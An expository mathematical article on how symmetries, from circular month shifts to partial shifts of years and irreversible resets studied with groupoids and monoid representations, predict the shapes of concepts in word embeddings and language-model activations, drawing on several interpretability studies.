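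Analysts often add a small constant to every count to avoid such extremes. Storan and colleagues added 0.25 for the sky and 0.5 for Bach's chords, but nothing for the months. The constant makes the ratio depend on word frequency again. Suppose two words have 300 mentions each, and chance predicts that they appear together 0.17 times. If they never do, adding 0.25 gives a ratio of 0.25/0.17, or about 1.5. Their entry is then positive, as if they appeared together more often than chance predicts. Two more common words that also never appear together, when chance predicts two occasions, get a ratio of 0.25/2, or 0.125, and a strongly negative entry.

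Noise also splits equal eigenvalues. If the entries have independent errors of similar size, the average split is about 2.5 times the size of those errors. For months with 3,000 mentions that co-occur five times as often as expected by chance, the error in an entry of M* is about 0.06, so the typical split is 0.15. On these assumptions, noise could account for the observed split of 0.12 in the second pair but not the 0.58 in the first. Real mentions cluster, as in lists of dates, so the errors are larger than the Poisson formula gives. Resampling long stretches of text accounts for this clustering.

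The best remedy is more text. In Storan and colleagues' simulations of the sky, a perfectly symmetric source needed 32 to 64 times as many counts as the guides supplied before it matched the score of Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters. When no more text is available, it helps to pool the counts by adding up the observed co-occurrences of all twelve pairs of neighbouring months, adding up the expected ones, and dividing the first total by the second. This gives rare pairs less weight than averaging twelve noisy ratios would. The pooled ratio estimates only the symmetric part, so the individual entries are still needed to judge whether the symmetry holds.

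### Measuring the skew

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition of unequal frequency. A dataset has *distributional symmetry breaking* if some example *x* and its transformed version *gx* are not equally probable. A set of coffee mug photographs has it, for example, because mugs usually stand upright. The definition concerns how often inputs occur, not whether the correct answer changes when an input is transformed.

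To measure the skew, Lawrence and colleagues transform half of the data at random and train a classifier to tell the two halves apart. Its accuracy on new examples is the score. When the data form a single *orbit*, a set of *r* members that the transformations carry into one another, the best possible accuracy is

$$m=1-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{r}\min\!\Big(\frac1r,\theta_i\Big)$$

where θ*ᵢ* is the probability of member *i*. The classifier sees one example at a time, and its best strategy is to guess "transformed" for members that are rarer than 1/*r* and "original" for the others. Equal probabilities give one half, which is pure guessing. If only one of the twelve months ever occurred, the score would be 1 − 1/24, or 0.958.

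If the other eleven months have 3,000 mentions each, "may" makes up about 37 per cent of the month words in text8 before filtering. It contributes 1/12 to the sum, because 1/12 is smaller than its probability, and the other eleven contribute the remaining 63 per cent. The score is 1 − ½(0.083 + 0.633), or about 0.64. After filtering, the score is between 0.51 and 0.53 across the known range of counts, which is close to perfect balance.

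Yet the score doesn't show whether M* is symmetric. If we replaced the 16,000 verbs with 16,000 more mentions of the month, with its usual neighboring words, the score would stay at 0.64 but the damage to M* would disappear. Conversely, twelve equally frequent words can have very uneven co-occurrences. The score is a useful warning for learners that fit raw counts, but checking the symmetry of M* requires looking at the co-occurrences themselves.

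### When enforcing the symmetry hurts

One way to impose a symmetry on skewed data is to train on randomly transformed copies, a technique called data augmentation. Lawrence and colleagues found that this can lower accuracy even when the transformation doesn't change the correct answer. On ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional models of everyday objects, a network classified 78.1 per cent of the original test objects correctly when trained without rotations and 62.0 per cent when trained with random rotations. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell less, from 98.8 to 97.6 per cent.

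Skew alone does not predict whether augmentation does harm. QM9, a set of small molecules, scored 98.3 per cent on the classifier test, higher than ModelNet40's 93.9, but augmentation helped or made little difference for nearly all of its properties. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether an object's orientation carries information about its label. They estimated orientations with an untrained network and tried to predict labels from the orientations alone. Accuracy on ModelNet40 was 12.5 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent after random rotation. For the QM9 properties they tried, using the orientations reduced the error by only a few per cent.

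They also analyse linear regression. A feature that changes under the symmetry can still be useful if it correlates with one that does not, but augmentation makes it unusable. When there are more data points than features, removing such features still always helps, because there are fewer coefficients to estimate. When there are more features than data points, removing them hurts if a few strong correlations link the two kinds of feature.

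Similarly, if we moved all the month names in each passage forward by the same random number of months, every month would become equally frequent, and the month–month part of M* would become exactly symmetric. But "ski" would occur as often with July as with January. The seasonal words that preserve the circle in a large vocabulary would no longer distinguish one month from another, and a low-dimensional embedding could lose the circle. Dividing by frequency or removing the verb "may" corrects a specific fault, whereas making the text itself symmetric also removes the information from which the model learned the calendar.

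### What is known about language models

No published work appears to compare how often a weekday or month occurs in a language model's training data with the length or position of its activation vector. Engels and colleagues did not set out to measure frequency effects. The best evidence of distorted spacing is the irregular heptagon of weekdays that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts used every weekday equally often, so an unbalanced sample cannot be the cause. Unequal frequency in the training data has not been tested as a cause.

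The one clear outlier is May, which Karkada and colleagues found displaced in Gemma 2 2B. Context reduces the displacement without changing the word's frequency in the training data, which suggests that the cause is the word's ambiguity rather than its frequency. The way the model divides text into tokens also causes distortions. Its main pattern for the American states separates two-token names, such as "New York", from one-token names. Any study of frequency would have to control for token count, because common words tend to have fewer tokens.

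Correlating the seven gaps with word counts would prove little. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and several models trained on similar web text are not independent evidence. A more convincing test would be to train two small language models from the same random seed, one on ordinary text and the other on text in which a neutral placeholder replaces a random half of the mentions of July. The remaining mentions would appear in the same contexts on average, so M* predicts no systematic change in July's position. If a model behaves as if it learns raw covariance, it should give July a shorter vector in the same direction.

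## Treating symmetries that hold on only part of a concept

For the historical years from 1700 to 2020, a shift such as "ten years later" applies to only part of the family. As with the months, we can hypothesize that the entry of M* for two years depends only on how far apart they are. But the years don't form a cycle, so 1700 and 2020 are 320 years apart. Under this hypothesis, M* is a *Toeplitz* table, which means that each diagonal is constant, as in a circulant table, but the rows don't wrap round at the edge.

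This is still a strong hypothesis about the table, because 321 numbers determine 51,681 entries that could otherwise all differ. But it no longer determines the eigenvectors. The months' eigenvectors were waves because a shift of the whole family left the table unchanged. The nearest equivalent for the years is a *truncated shift*, a matrix *N* that moves each year's value on to the next year and drops the last one. Applying *N* 321 times drops every value, so *N*³²¹ = 0. If *Nv* = λ*v* for a nonzero *v*, then λ³²¹*v* = 0, so λ must be zero. A wave would need a nonzero eigenvalue, so none of the truncated shift's eigenvectors are waves.

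### Waves on an interval

Karkada and colleagues get further by assuming a particular kernel. Measure time so that the range runs from −1 to 1, with 1860 at 0, and let co-occurrence decay as e^(−|*x*|/σ). If the years are close enough together to treat as a continuum, an eigenvector becomes a function φ that satisfies

$$\int_{-1}^{1}e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}\,\varphi(y)\,dy=\lambda\,\varphi(x)$$

Differentiating both sides twice gives

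$$\varphi''=-k^2\varphi,\qquad \lambda=\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}$$

The solutions are again sines and cosines, and slower waves have larger eigenvalues. The ends of the range determine which values of *k* are possible. At *x* = 1 every other year lies in the past, so moving *x* slightly later shrinks every term of the integral at the same relative rate, 1/σ. Hence φ′(1) = −φ(1)/σ, with the mirror image of this condition at −1. Substituting cos *kx* and sin *kx* gives

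$$k\tan k=\frac1\sigma\ \ (\text{cosines}),\qquad \tan k=-\sigma k\ \ (\text{sines})$$

With σ = 1, co-occurrence falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, over 160 years. The first four solutions are:

| Wave | *k* | Cycles over the range (*k*/π) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine | 0.860 | 0.27 | 1.149 |
| sine | 2.029 | 0.65 | 0.391 |
| cosine | 3.426 | 1.09 | 0.157 |
| sine | 4.913 | 1.56 | 0.080 |

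For the months, the number of cycles was always whole and most eigenvalues came in equal pairs. Neither is true here, so there is no circle.

Centring the embeddings changes this list slightly. The sines already average zero and stay as they are. Each cosine has its average subtracted, and its condition becomes

$$\tan k=\frac{k}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2}$$

With σ = 1, the broad hump at 0.860 disappears and 3.426 becomes 3.286. The two leading coordinates are then sin 2.03*x* and cos 3.29*x* minus its average. Plotted against each other, they trace a horseshoe, with 1860 at the bend. The sine peaks at *x* = 0.77, or about 1984, and then falls, so the tips of the horseshoe curl inwards.

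### The fit to real years

In word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the years from 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves closely, except for the kinks at the two world wars. They compared the two using plots rather than a goodness-of-fit score. Entries of M* for distant years are negative, but an exponential is always positive, so they added a constant to the measured kernel before fitting it. Centring should remove the effect of that constant.

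Gemma 2 2B shows a departure of another kind. It reads a year digit by digit, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another. Two years share their last two digits exactly when they are a multiple of 100 years apart, so this extra similarity still depends only on separation. It contradicts the exponential kernel but not the symmetry. (Numbers show the same mixture of order and repetition, and a later section works through it.)

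The analyst chose 1700 and 2020 as the ends of the range, so the points where the waves turn are not special dates for the model. Karkada and colleagues report that the overall shape hardly depends on the range, but the remaining dependence provides a further test. If σ is 1 for the full range, it must be 2 for the middle half, from 1780 to 1940, because σ is measured in units of half the range. The leading centred wave should then have *k* = 1.84 instead of 2.03, with no parameters left to adjust.

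### Shifts that stop at the edge

One way to keep the language of symmetry is to use a *partial action*, in which each shift applies only to the items it keeps within the concept's range. For the years 1700–2020, "ten years later" is a one-to-one map from 1700–2010 onto 1710–2020. Moving ten years forward and then ten back returns every year up to 2010 to itself but has no result for 2015, whereas a shift of zero applies to every year. Performing shifts in sequence therefore matches the single combined shift only where every step is defined.

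How an analyst treats moves that run off the edge affects the number of distinct actions and whether they can be undone. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) studies an agent on a two-by-two grid that wraps round at its edges. The agent's moves combine into a group of four distinct actions. Adding one wall raises the number to 26 if a blocked move leaves the agent where it is, and to 59 if a blocked move is undefined. For the years, a rule that stopped at 2020 would send both 2010 and 2015 there, so the move could not be undone. Leaving the move undefined keeps every remaining step reversible.

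Reversible steps of this kind form a *groupoid*. *Groupoids* (Weinstein, 1996) introduces the idea with a tiled bathroom floor. An infinite tiling has infinitely many symmetries, but a finite rectangular floor has only four, even though its pattern visibly repeats. Similarly, the full range of years from 1700 to 2020 has only two symmetries, leaving the years alone and reversing their order.

A groupoid describes individual moves instead of transformations of the whole family. It consists of points and arrows between them. Two arrows compose if the first ends where the second starts. Every point has an identity arrow, which starts and ends at that point, and every arrow has an inverse. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo, 2026) gives whole-number shifts on an interval as an elementary example. For the years, each starting year has one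 arrow for each shift that stays in range.

### Why the groupoid alone predicts no shape

Groupoids do not have their own list of irreps that includes the waves on an interval. A representation of a groupoid assigns a vector space to each point and an invertible matrix to each arrow, so that composing arrows multiplies their matrices. A groupoid is connected if arrows link any two points. A standard theorem that Ibort and colleagues restate reduces the representations of a connected groupoid to those of its *isotropy group*, the arrows from one point to itself.

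The only shift that takes 1850 to 1850 is the shift by zero, so the isotropy group is trivial and its only irrep is the number 1. If we choose axes in the space at 1700 and carry them to every other year along the single arrow that leads there, every arrow's matrix becomes the identity. The representation is then described entirely by its dimension, and we can't derive a horseshoe from that alone.

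This groupoid contains no information about time. It has exactly one arrow from each year to each other year, as would a groupoid on 321 words picked at random. Weinstein calls this the *pair groupoid* and shows that functions on its arrows multiply like *n*-by-*n* matrices. According to *Partial and global representations of finite groups* (2020), the algebra of any connected groupoid with *m* points consists of *m*-by-*m* matrices with entries from the algebra of the isotropy group. If that group is trivial, the algebra includes every *m*-by-*m* matrix, so the groupoid rules out no table.

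The groupoid alone doesn't explain the circle of months either. Exactly one shift takes any given month to any other, so the months' groupoid is the pair groupoid on twelve points. The circle came from requiring a single shift to move all twelve months at once, and the groupoid alone doesn't include that requirement.

### Choosing which pairs are equivalent

Ibort and colleagues restore the requirement by having the analyst choose which local bisections of the groupoid count as symmetries. A *local bisection* consists of one arrow from each point in some region, with no two arrows ending at the same point, so it moves the whole region together. They prove that, in the simplest case, with one number per point, a table respects the symmetry exactly if its entry for a pair of points equals its entry for the pair's image under every chosen bisection.

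The same groupoid gives very different predictions depending on which bisections are allowed. If they are shifts by a fixed number of years, the pair 1850 and 1860 is equivalent to 1900 and 1910, and the table is Toeplitz, with 321 free numbers. If every bisection is allowed, any two different years are equivalent to any other two, so the table has two free numbers and all the years are equally far apart. If the only bisections allowed are those that leave every point in place, all 51,681 entries are free.

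To claim that the years have a partial symmetry is thus to claim that certain pairs of years should have equal entries. An analyst can score this claim as for the months, by averaging the entries in each set of pairs and computing R². Short families need more care than the months did. Twelve ordered words form 66 pairs with eleven different separations, and the largest separation occurs only once, so its average fits perfectly. Even with shuffled labels, the averages would explain about 15 per cent of the variation between different words, compared with about 8 per cent for a cycle of twelve.

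### When the classes fix the eigenvectors

Sorting the pairs into classes can do more than restrict the table. For each class *d*, write a matrix *A_d* with a 1 for every pair in the class and 0 elsewhere. The table is then

$$M=\sum_d C(d)\,A_d$$

If the class matrices are symmetric and commute with one another, they share a set of eigenvectors. These are also eigenvectors of *M* for any values of *C*, so the kernel changes only the eigenvalues.

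There is a simple condition that guarantees this. Take two words *x* and *y*, and count the words *z* for which *x* and *z* are in class *i* while *z* and *y* are in class *j*. If the count depends only on the class of *x* and *y*, for every choice of *i* and *j*, the classes form an *association scheme* (which also requires each word's pair with itself to be in a class of its own). The count is an entry of *A_iA_j*, so this product is a combination of symmetric class matrices and must itself be symmetric. Hence

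$$A_iA_j=(A_iA_j)^{\top}=A_jA_i$$

The months form an association scheme. Nine animals (three birds, three fish and three insects) would also form one if co-occurrence depended only on whether two words were the same, of the same kind or of different kinds. Three numbers would then determine the co-occurrence table. As long as the relevant eigenvalues are positive, a full centred embedding puts the three kinds at the corners of an equilateral triangle and, in six further dimensions, the members of each kind at the corners of their own triangle. The three numbers affect only the sizes of the triangles. Some association schemes have no symmetries apart from the identity, so this kind of prediction doesn't need a group.

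### Three years that fail the test

The Toeplitz classes are not an association scheme, and 1900, 1910 and 1920 are enough to show it. The matrices for separations of ten and twenty years are

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and their products are

$$A_1A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

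The trouble comes from the ends: 1910 has two neighbours, while 1900 and 1920 have one each.

Let the table have *a* on the diagonal, *b* for neighbours and *c* for the outer pair. The pattern (1, 0, −1) is an eigenvector for any values of the three. The other two eigenvectors have the form (1, *t*, 1), with

$$t=\frac{-c\pm\sqrt{c^2+8b^2}}{2b}$$

If *c* is 0, *t* is ±1.41. If *c* equals *b*, *t* is 1 or −2. The kernel therefore changes the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. (Centring hides this for three words, because (1, −2, 1) is the only even pattern that adds up to zero. With four words the dependence on the kernel returns.)

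The reflection symmetry remains. Reversing the order of the years leaves any symmetric Toeplitz table unchanged, so each eigenvector whose eigenvalue is not repeated must be either even or odd about the midpoint. For the years from 1700 to 2020, the even vectors span 161 dimensions and the odd vectors span 160. An analyst can test for this symmetry without knowing the kernel, because each leading component should be almost purely even or odd about 1860, whereas a random direction would be about half of each. More specific properties, such as the number of cycles or where the waves turn, depend on the kernel.

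Away from the ends of the range, partial symmetry behaves much like full symmetry. The kernel matters less when the range is long compared with the decay. With σ = 0.1, the first two uncentred values of *k* are 1.43 and 2.86, near the 1.57 and 3.14 that they approach as σ shrinks. Ibort and colleagues prove a related result for networks with several layers. If each of two layers connects only points within a distance *r*, their combination still respects a partial shift exactly, provided that one trims a margin of *r* from the region being moved.

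### Curves from order and distance

A horseshoe alone is not evidence of a hidden symmetry group. Statisticians have known the shape for decades. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) measured how often each pair of 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives disagreed over 669 votes. Multidimensional scaling, a standard method for turning distances into a map, produced two horseshoes from these data, roughly one for each party.

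Diaconis and colleagues explain this by placing the legislators at equal intervals along a line from left to right. Each bill has a cut-off point on the line, and legislators on opposite sides of it vote differently. If the cut-offs are spread evenly, the chance that two legislators disagree equals the distance between them. They then discount large distances with an exponential, which gives essentially the same centred kernel as for the years. This account uses no group. The evenly spread cut-offs replace the translation symmetry by making disagreement depend only on distance. If the cut-offs clustered near the centre, the legislators would stay in order but would no longer be equally spaced.

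Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, drop the group on purpose. They define a feature as a *metric space*, a set of values with a distance between any two. The set can be a line, a circle or a tree of categories. Their main hypothesis is that for nearby values the cosine between the model's vectors is a smooth, decreasing function *g* of the squared distance *d*². Vectors of length 1 satisfy

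$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2$$

so a small step of length *d* in the feature becomes a step of length √(−2*g*′(0)) *d* in the model. Adding up small steps gives their theorem: lengths measured along the curve are proportional to lengths in the feature.

This hypothesis conflicts with the exponential kernel at short distances. The squared distance between two nearby vectors is 2(1 − e^(−*d*/σ)), which is close to 2*d*/σ. Because it shrinks in proportion to *d* rather than *d*², the curve's measured length grows without limit as it is divided into smaller steps. A real embedding has finite length because it keeps finitely many waves. However, each fast wave added contributes about the same amount to the squared length of a small step, so the measured length grows roughly as the square root of the number of waves kept. Lengths from two analyses are comparable only if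 both keep the same number of dimensions. Modell and colleagues generally had to project onto a few dimensions before distances matched at all.

They tested the theorem on GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999. The years lay along the curve in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between year and position. But they were not evenly spaced, and recent years were farther apart. When they replaced the year with log(2019 − year), using the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation between distance on this scale and distance along the curve reached 0.99. On the log scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

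A logarithmic scale also has a partial symmetry, but the operation is "twice as long ago" instead of "ten years later". Seen from 2019, the pair 1999 and 1979 is equivalent to the pair 1979 and 1939. Such a scale also breaks the even–odd split about the middle of the century. The result concerns another model and a shorter range, so it doesn't refute the Toeplitz account of Wikipedia embeddings, but equal calendar intervals may not be the right equivalence for every model.

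Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed. Choosing the scale afterward is risky because any curve of finite length passes the path-length test perfectly if the analyst may use distance along the curve as the scale. The Toeplitz hypothesis is harder to satisfy, even with a free choice of scale, because it also requires distant pairs at equal separations to be equally similar, so the curve must bend in the same way all along its length. The path-length test is informative only if the scale is chosen beforehand. If the logarithm reflects how recent a year is to the model, then the logarithm for a model trained on text up to 2025 should use a number several years later than 2019.

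### Which ordered features form curves

Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied four ordered quantities in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of a number. The activations formed one-dimensional curves when the model could work out the value from the current token. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract the value from meaning, the activations were higher-dimensional or had no coherent shape. An explanation based only on the order of the values would wrongly predict a curve in every case.

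Dates can form a curve in a model's activations even when the text doesn't mention them. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gave Llama 2-7b the titles and creators of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. His method searches for functions of the release date that a linear readout of the activations can predict, and the leading ones together trace a curve. He also changed the years in the model's answers by moving its activations along this curve. A later section covers this kind of evidence.

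The method builds these functions from short, smoothly joined pieces, so it doesn't assume that they are sines and cosines, or even that years are equally spaced. This makes it a good test of a partial symmetry of release dates. If equal intervals are equivalent and the sample covers the years evenly, the leading functions should be even or odd about 1985. If the model uses a logarithmic scale, they should change faster towards 2020.

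## Treating actions that cannot be undone

The operation "ten years later" can be reversed by "ten years earlier" wherever it has a result, but rounding to the nearest ten cannot be reversed. Rounding is also *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice is the same as doing it once. If a group element *r* is idempotent, then *r*² = *r*, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of *r* gives *r* = 1, the operation that changes nothing. Rounding changes some numbers, so it cannot belong to any group. Other idempotent operations include replacing a date with its month and any reset, such as "set the switch to off".

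A *monoid* is a set of operations that contains the identity and every composition of its members, which need not have inverses. (A *semigroup* can lack the identity.) The formal definition also requires associativity, which composition always satisfies. Any collection of operations on words therefore generates a monoid, so claiming that a model's operations form a monoid rules out nothing. A hypothesis has to specify which monoid, and there are many candidates. There is only one group with seven elements, but *A Neural Network for Semigroups* (Balzin and Shminke, 2021) gives the number of seven-element semigroups as 836,021, even when those that differ only in their labels or in the order of multiplication count as the same.

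### A world with a consumable object

Dean and colleagues describe a small world in which some changes are permanent. An agent moves left or right around a ring of four places, one of which holds an object the agent can consume. Trying to consume it does nothing if the agent is somewhere else or the object is already gone. They treat two sequences of moves as the same action if they have the same result from every state, and their algorithm found 64 actions. Each action is determined by the distance it moves the agent and the set of starting places from which the agent consumes the object along the way. There are four distances and 2⁴ = 16 sets, which gives 4 × 16 = 64 actions.

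These actions form a monoid but not a group, because no action restores the object once it has been consumed. Only the four actions that never consume the object have inverses.

If the agent is not allowed to try consuming the object from the wrong place, Dean and colleagues find 20 actions instead of 64. Four are pure shifts. The other 16 consume the object exactly once, with one action for each combination of starting and finishing place. Some pairs of these 20 actions cannot be performed in sequence, so the actions no longer form a monoid.

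### Irreps without inverses

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) report that small networks trained to compose group elements use irreducible representations (irreps). To combine *a* and *b*, such a network turns them into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) and multiplies these to get ρ(*ab*). It then scores each candidate answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), which is largest when *c* = *ab*. In an appendix, Chughtai and colleagues suggest extending the task to semigroups but mistakenly write that semigroups have no equivalent of representation theory. Alfred Clifford published work on the matrix representations of semigroups in 1942, and Douglas Munn and Iosif Ponizovskii extended it in the 1950s.

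A monoid representation is like a group representation, except that its matrices need not be invertible. The main theorem reduces the irreducible representations of a finite monoid to those of groups inside it. *On the irreducible representations of a finite semigroup* (Ganyushkin, Mazorchuk and Steinberg, 2007) gives a short proof.

Each idempotent *e* has such a group, called the *maximal subgroup* at *e*. It consists of the elements *s* with *es* = *se* = *s* that have an inverse relative to *e*, meaning an element *t* with *et* = *te* = *t* and *st* = *ts* = *e*. For example, let *e* send every month to the first month of its quarter. Among all maps from the months to themselves, the maximal subgroup at *e* consists of the 24 ways to permute the four quarters.

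Two elements are in the same class if we can get each from the other by multiplying on the left and right. Idempotents in the same class have isomorphic groups. By the Clifford–Munn–Ponizovskii theorem, if we take one of these groups from each class that contains an idempotent, their irreps correspond one to one with the irreps of the monoid.

The proof starts with an irrep of the monoid and the lowest class of elements that does not act as zero, with classes ordered so that multiplication moves down. This class contains an idempotent *e*, whose matrix projects the space onto a subspace. The maximal subgroup at *e* acts irreducibly on that subspace. Conversely, each irrep of the subgroup comes from exactly one irrep of the monoid with this lowest class.

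Even a large monoid can have a short list of irreps. The maps from the twelve months to themselves form a monoid with about 8.9 trillion elements. *The sympathetic sceptic's guide to semigroup representations* (Everitt, 2019) states that the maximal subgroups of such a monoid are the groups of all permutations of *m* objects, here with *m* from 1 to 12. Over the complex numbers, these groups have only 271 irreps in total.

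### Two resets

For groups, the list of irreps is enough to build every representation. For monoids it is not, as a light switch shows. Let *a* set the switch to off and *b* set it to on, and let *ab* mean "first *b*, then *a*". The last reset always wins, so *ab* = *a* and *ba* = *b*. With the identity, these resets form a monoid of three elements. If we write "off" as the vector (1, 0) and "on" as (0, 1), the matrices are

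$$a=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The difference between the resets is not zero, but its square is:

$$(a-b)^2=a^2-ab-ba+b^2=a-a-b+b=0$$

Ganyushkin and colleagues show that when every element is idempotent, as all three are here, every irrep is one-dimensional and assigns each element either 0 or 1. There are two irreps here, and both assign 1 to the identity. One assigns 0 to both resets, *a* and *b*, and the other assigns 1 to both, so a representation built by placing irreps side by side cannot distinguish "set to off" from "set to on".

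The two-dimensional action does distinguish them, so it cannot split into irreps. Both resets send (1, −1) to zero, so the line through that vector is a smaller representation. Splitting the plane would require a second line that both resets map into itself. But *a* sends every vector to a multiple of (1, 0), and *b* sends every vector to a multiple of (0, 1), so no such line exists.

Other coordinates show where the information goes. Let *x* be −1 for off and 1 for on, and add a second coordinate that is always 1. Then

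$$a=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the two irreps, which are the same for both resets. The entry above the diagonal is the value that the reset writes. A neural-network layer can perform a reset by multiplying a feature by zero and adding a constant.

A quick check for this problem is to add up the squares of the irreps' dimensions. With complex numbers, every representation splits into irreps exactly when this sum equals the number of elements. The twelve month shifts have twelve one-dimensional irreps, so all their representations split. The two-reset monoid has three elements but only two irreps, both one-dimensional, so some of its representations don't split. The missing dimension comes from *a* − *b*. For a family of monoids that includes this one, *The Quiver of the Semigroup Algebra of a Left Regular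 Band* describes what the irreps leave out, using a directed graph with one point per irrep. The graph for the two resets has two points joined by a single arrow.

### What feature predictions lose

The derivation of the months' circle used matrices that preserve lengths. A reset cannot preserve lengths, because it sends different vectors to the same place. No choice of axes makes both *a* and *b* perpendicular projections, because they are different resets that both erase the line through (1, −1), and two perpendicular projections that erase the same line are identical. The averaging procedure that turns an approximate representation into an exact one does not work here either, because it uses the inverse of every matrix and a reset has no inverse.

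The link to word counts also fails. For the months, we required M* to stay the same when a shift moves all the words. If M* stayed the same under a reset to January, every entry would have to equal the entry for January paired with itself. If it stayed the same under rounding, all the numbers that round to 50 would have to share one vector. An irreversible operation can be a symmetry of the table only if the model does not distinguish the words that the operation merges. Such an operation therefore gives us no perpendicular planes of eigenvectors, and so no circles.

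We can still impose the weaker requirement that some fixed map sends each word's vector to the vector of the word that the operation gives. For resets, this does not constrain the shape the vectors form. The seven weekdays can sit at any seven points, and each reset, such as "set the day to Monday", can send the whole space to that day's point. These maps compose correctly whether the points form a heptagon, a line or a random scatter. All of these arrangements have the same kinds of irreps, so the irreps do not determine the arrangement. For a group, they would determine the representation up to a change of axes.

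Adding resets to a group, however, preserves the group's predictions. The twelve month shifts and the twelve resets ("set the month to January", "set the month to February" and so on) form a monoid with 24 elements. The shifts still require equally spaced points on circles, and a reset sends each circle to one of its points. The resets add one small prediction, that the model needs a constant term to perform them on centred month vectors. These vectors add up to zero, and a linear map sends zero to zero, but a reset to January would have to send their sum to twelve times January's vector, which is not zero.

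### One-way changes that still split

Some irreversible operations are much better behaved than a pair of competing resets. In an *inverse monoid*, every element *s* has exactly one partner *s*\* with

$$s\,s^*s=s,\qquad s^*s\,s^*=s^*$$

Everitt's main example is the set of all one-to-one maps between parts of a set, which includes "ten years later" on a finite range. Each map's partner reverses it and is defined only on the values the map reaches. The two resets do not form an inverse monoid, because both *a* and *b* meet the conditions for being *a*'s partner.

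For a finite inverse monoid, sums of elements multiply like sums of arrows in a groupoid, the structure of reversible arrows used for the years. *Möbius Functions and Semigroup Representation Theory II* explains the translation, and *A Groupoid Approach to Discrete Inverse Semigroup Algebras* (2009) extends it to all inverse semigroups. The translation replaces each partial map with a combination of itself and its restrictions to smaller parts, with signs chosen so that two combinations have a nonzero product only if the first ends exactly where the second begins. Over the real or complex numbers, every representation of a finite inverse monoid then splits into irreps.

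The 64 actions in the world of Dean and colleagues form an inverse monoid, so the permanent loss of the object does not prevent splitting into irreps. We can represent the world's eight states as eight perpendicular vectors. For each place, we subtract the vector for "agent here, object gone" from the vector for "agent here, object present". Consuming the object sends the difference for that place to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. These four differences form one irrep. Only the shifts affect the four "object gone" vectors, which they move around a ring. The space these vectors span splits into a constant pattern, a plane that turns 90 degrees per step and an alternating pattern. In suitable axes, the shifts preserve lengths and consuming is a perpendicular projection.

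Over the complex numbers, the monoid has 13 irreps, and the squares of their dimensions add up to 64. The resets failed this check because they can write two different values. Consuming can only change "present" to "gone", and no element of the monoid changes it back.

### Networks trained beyond groups

The scoring step that Chughtai and colleagues found needs an inverse for every candidate answer. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied what a network does when some answers have no inverse. They trained a one-layer transformer to multiply whole numbers modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. Multiplying by 5 loses information there, but numbers that have the same greatest common divisor with 165 form a group. Similarly, modulo 15, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a group with identity 6. In this group, 3 and 12 are inverses because 3 × 12 = 36, which leaves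 a remainder of 6 when divided by 15.

Chen and colleagues proposed that the network first works out which of the eight groups contains the answer, then scores the candidates with that group's own irreps and inverses. The embeddings fit this account well, with 8 of 79 possible frequencies explaining 97 per cent of the variance among the 80 invertible numbers. The predicted scores explained from 71 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs for the largest group to 99 per cent for a group of only two numbers. The evidence is correlational, since Chen and colleagues did not change the network's internal features to see whether its answers changed.

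Modulus 165 is also an easy case. The monoid is commutative and is a union of groups, so it is an inverse monoid and all its representations split. A modulus divisible by a square would be a harder test. For example, 2 × 2 = 0 modulo 4, so the matrix for 2 minus the matrix for 0 squares to zero, like *a* − *b*. Chen and colleagues leave such moduli to future work.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026), in *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, trained networks on a much wider range of multiplication rules. Here, an algebra is a vector space with a multiplication that distributes over addition. For pairs of numbers modulo 7, there are 7⁸ = 5,764,801 such rules. The team sampled rules with different combinations of associativity, commutativity and an identity element. Networks most easily learned the rules that were associative and commutative but had no identity element, so a task can be easy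 to learn without resembling a group in every respect.

They also tested whether a single bilinear rule could turn the network's features for two inputs into its features for their product. The fit was poor until the network began to answer unseen questions correctly, and then improved sharply. However, the test used the complex numbers modulo 7, where every nonzero element has an inverse because −1 has no square root modulo 7. The multiplication is therefore a group of 48 elements with a zero added, so the result gives little evidence about how networks represent competing resets.

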